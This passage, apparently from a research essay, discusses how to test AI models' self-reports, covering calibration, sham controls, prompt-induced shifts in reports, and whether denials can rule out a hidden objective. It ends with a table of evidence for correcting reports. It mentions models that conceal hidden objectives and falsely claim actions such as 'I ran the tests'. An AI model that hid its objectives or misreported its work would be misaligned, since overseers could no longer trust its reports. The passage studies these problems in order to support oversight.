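- *Calibration*. Of the reports a model makes with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The same applies to a probe that gives probabilities.

Sham controls like Ferrara's should accompany all of these, because a model that always answers yes will give the same answer under every paraphrase, and that answer will match the reading of any instrument that has correctly detected something.

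It isn't always obvious what counts as passing. In Konrad's experiments, a model failed if misleading examples in the prompt reliably moved its reports towards the wrong answer, and passed if the shift was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A small experiment could make passing too easy. All three models failed, but even the largest shift, Llama's, was only about 14% of the distance between the right answers and the wrong ones. It is better to estimate the size of the shift and weight the report accordingly. A source that does badly needn't be discarded, since its likelihood ratio just moves closer to 1.

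Barez and colleagues recommend using self-reports to suggest explanations and decide what to investigate first. They don't think a self-report alone can establish that a model has no hidden objective. They are right about any model that would deny a hidden objective 80% of the time if it had one. If confession training worked well enough, a denial could become good evidence, but only about objectives similar to those in the tests.

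The best evidence for correcting a report depends on what the report is about:

| What the report is about | Evidence best placed to correct it | What this evidence may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| An action: "I ran the tests" | Logs, files and other traces that the system can't alter | Whether the system knew that its report was false |
| A reason: "The professor's opinion made no difference" | Many runs with the suspected influence and many without it | What caused the answer in one particular run |
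| A current internal state: "Nothing has changed in my processing" | Probes tested on states that experimenters imposed, with sham trials for comparison | Whether the probes work on states that arise naturally |
| An experience: "I feel no distress" | In people, behaviour and bodily measures that fit many other people's reports. In models, no known evidence can correct the report, though evidence of how it arose can justify discounting it | In people, how well the measures apply to this person. In models, whether there is any experience at all |
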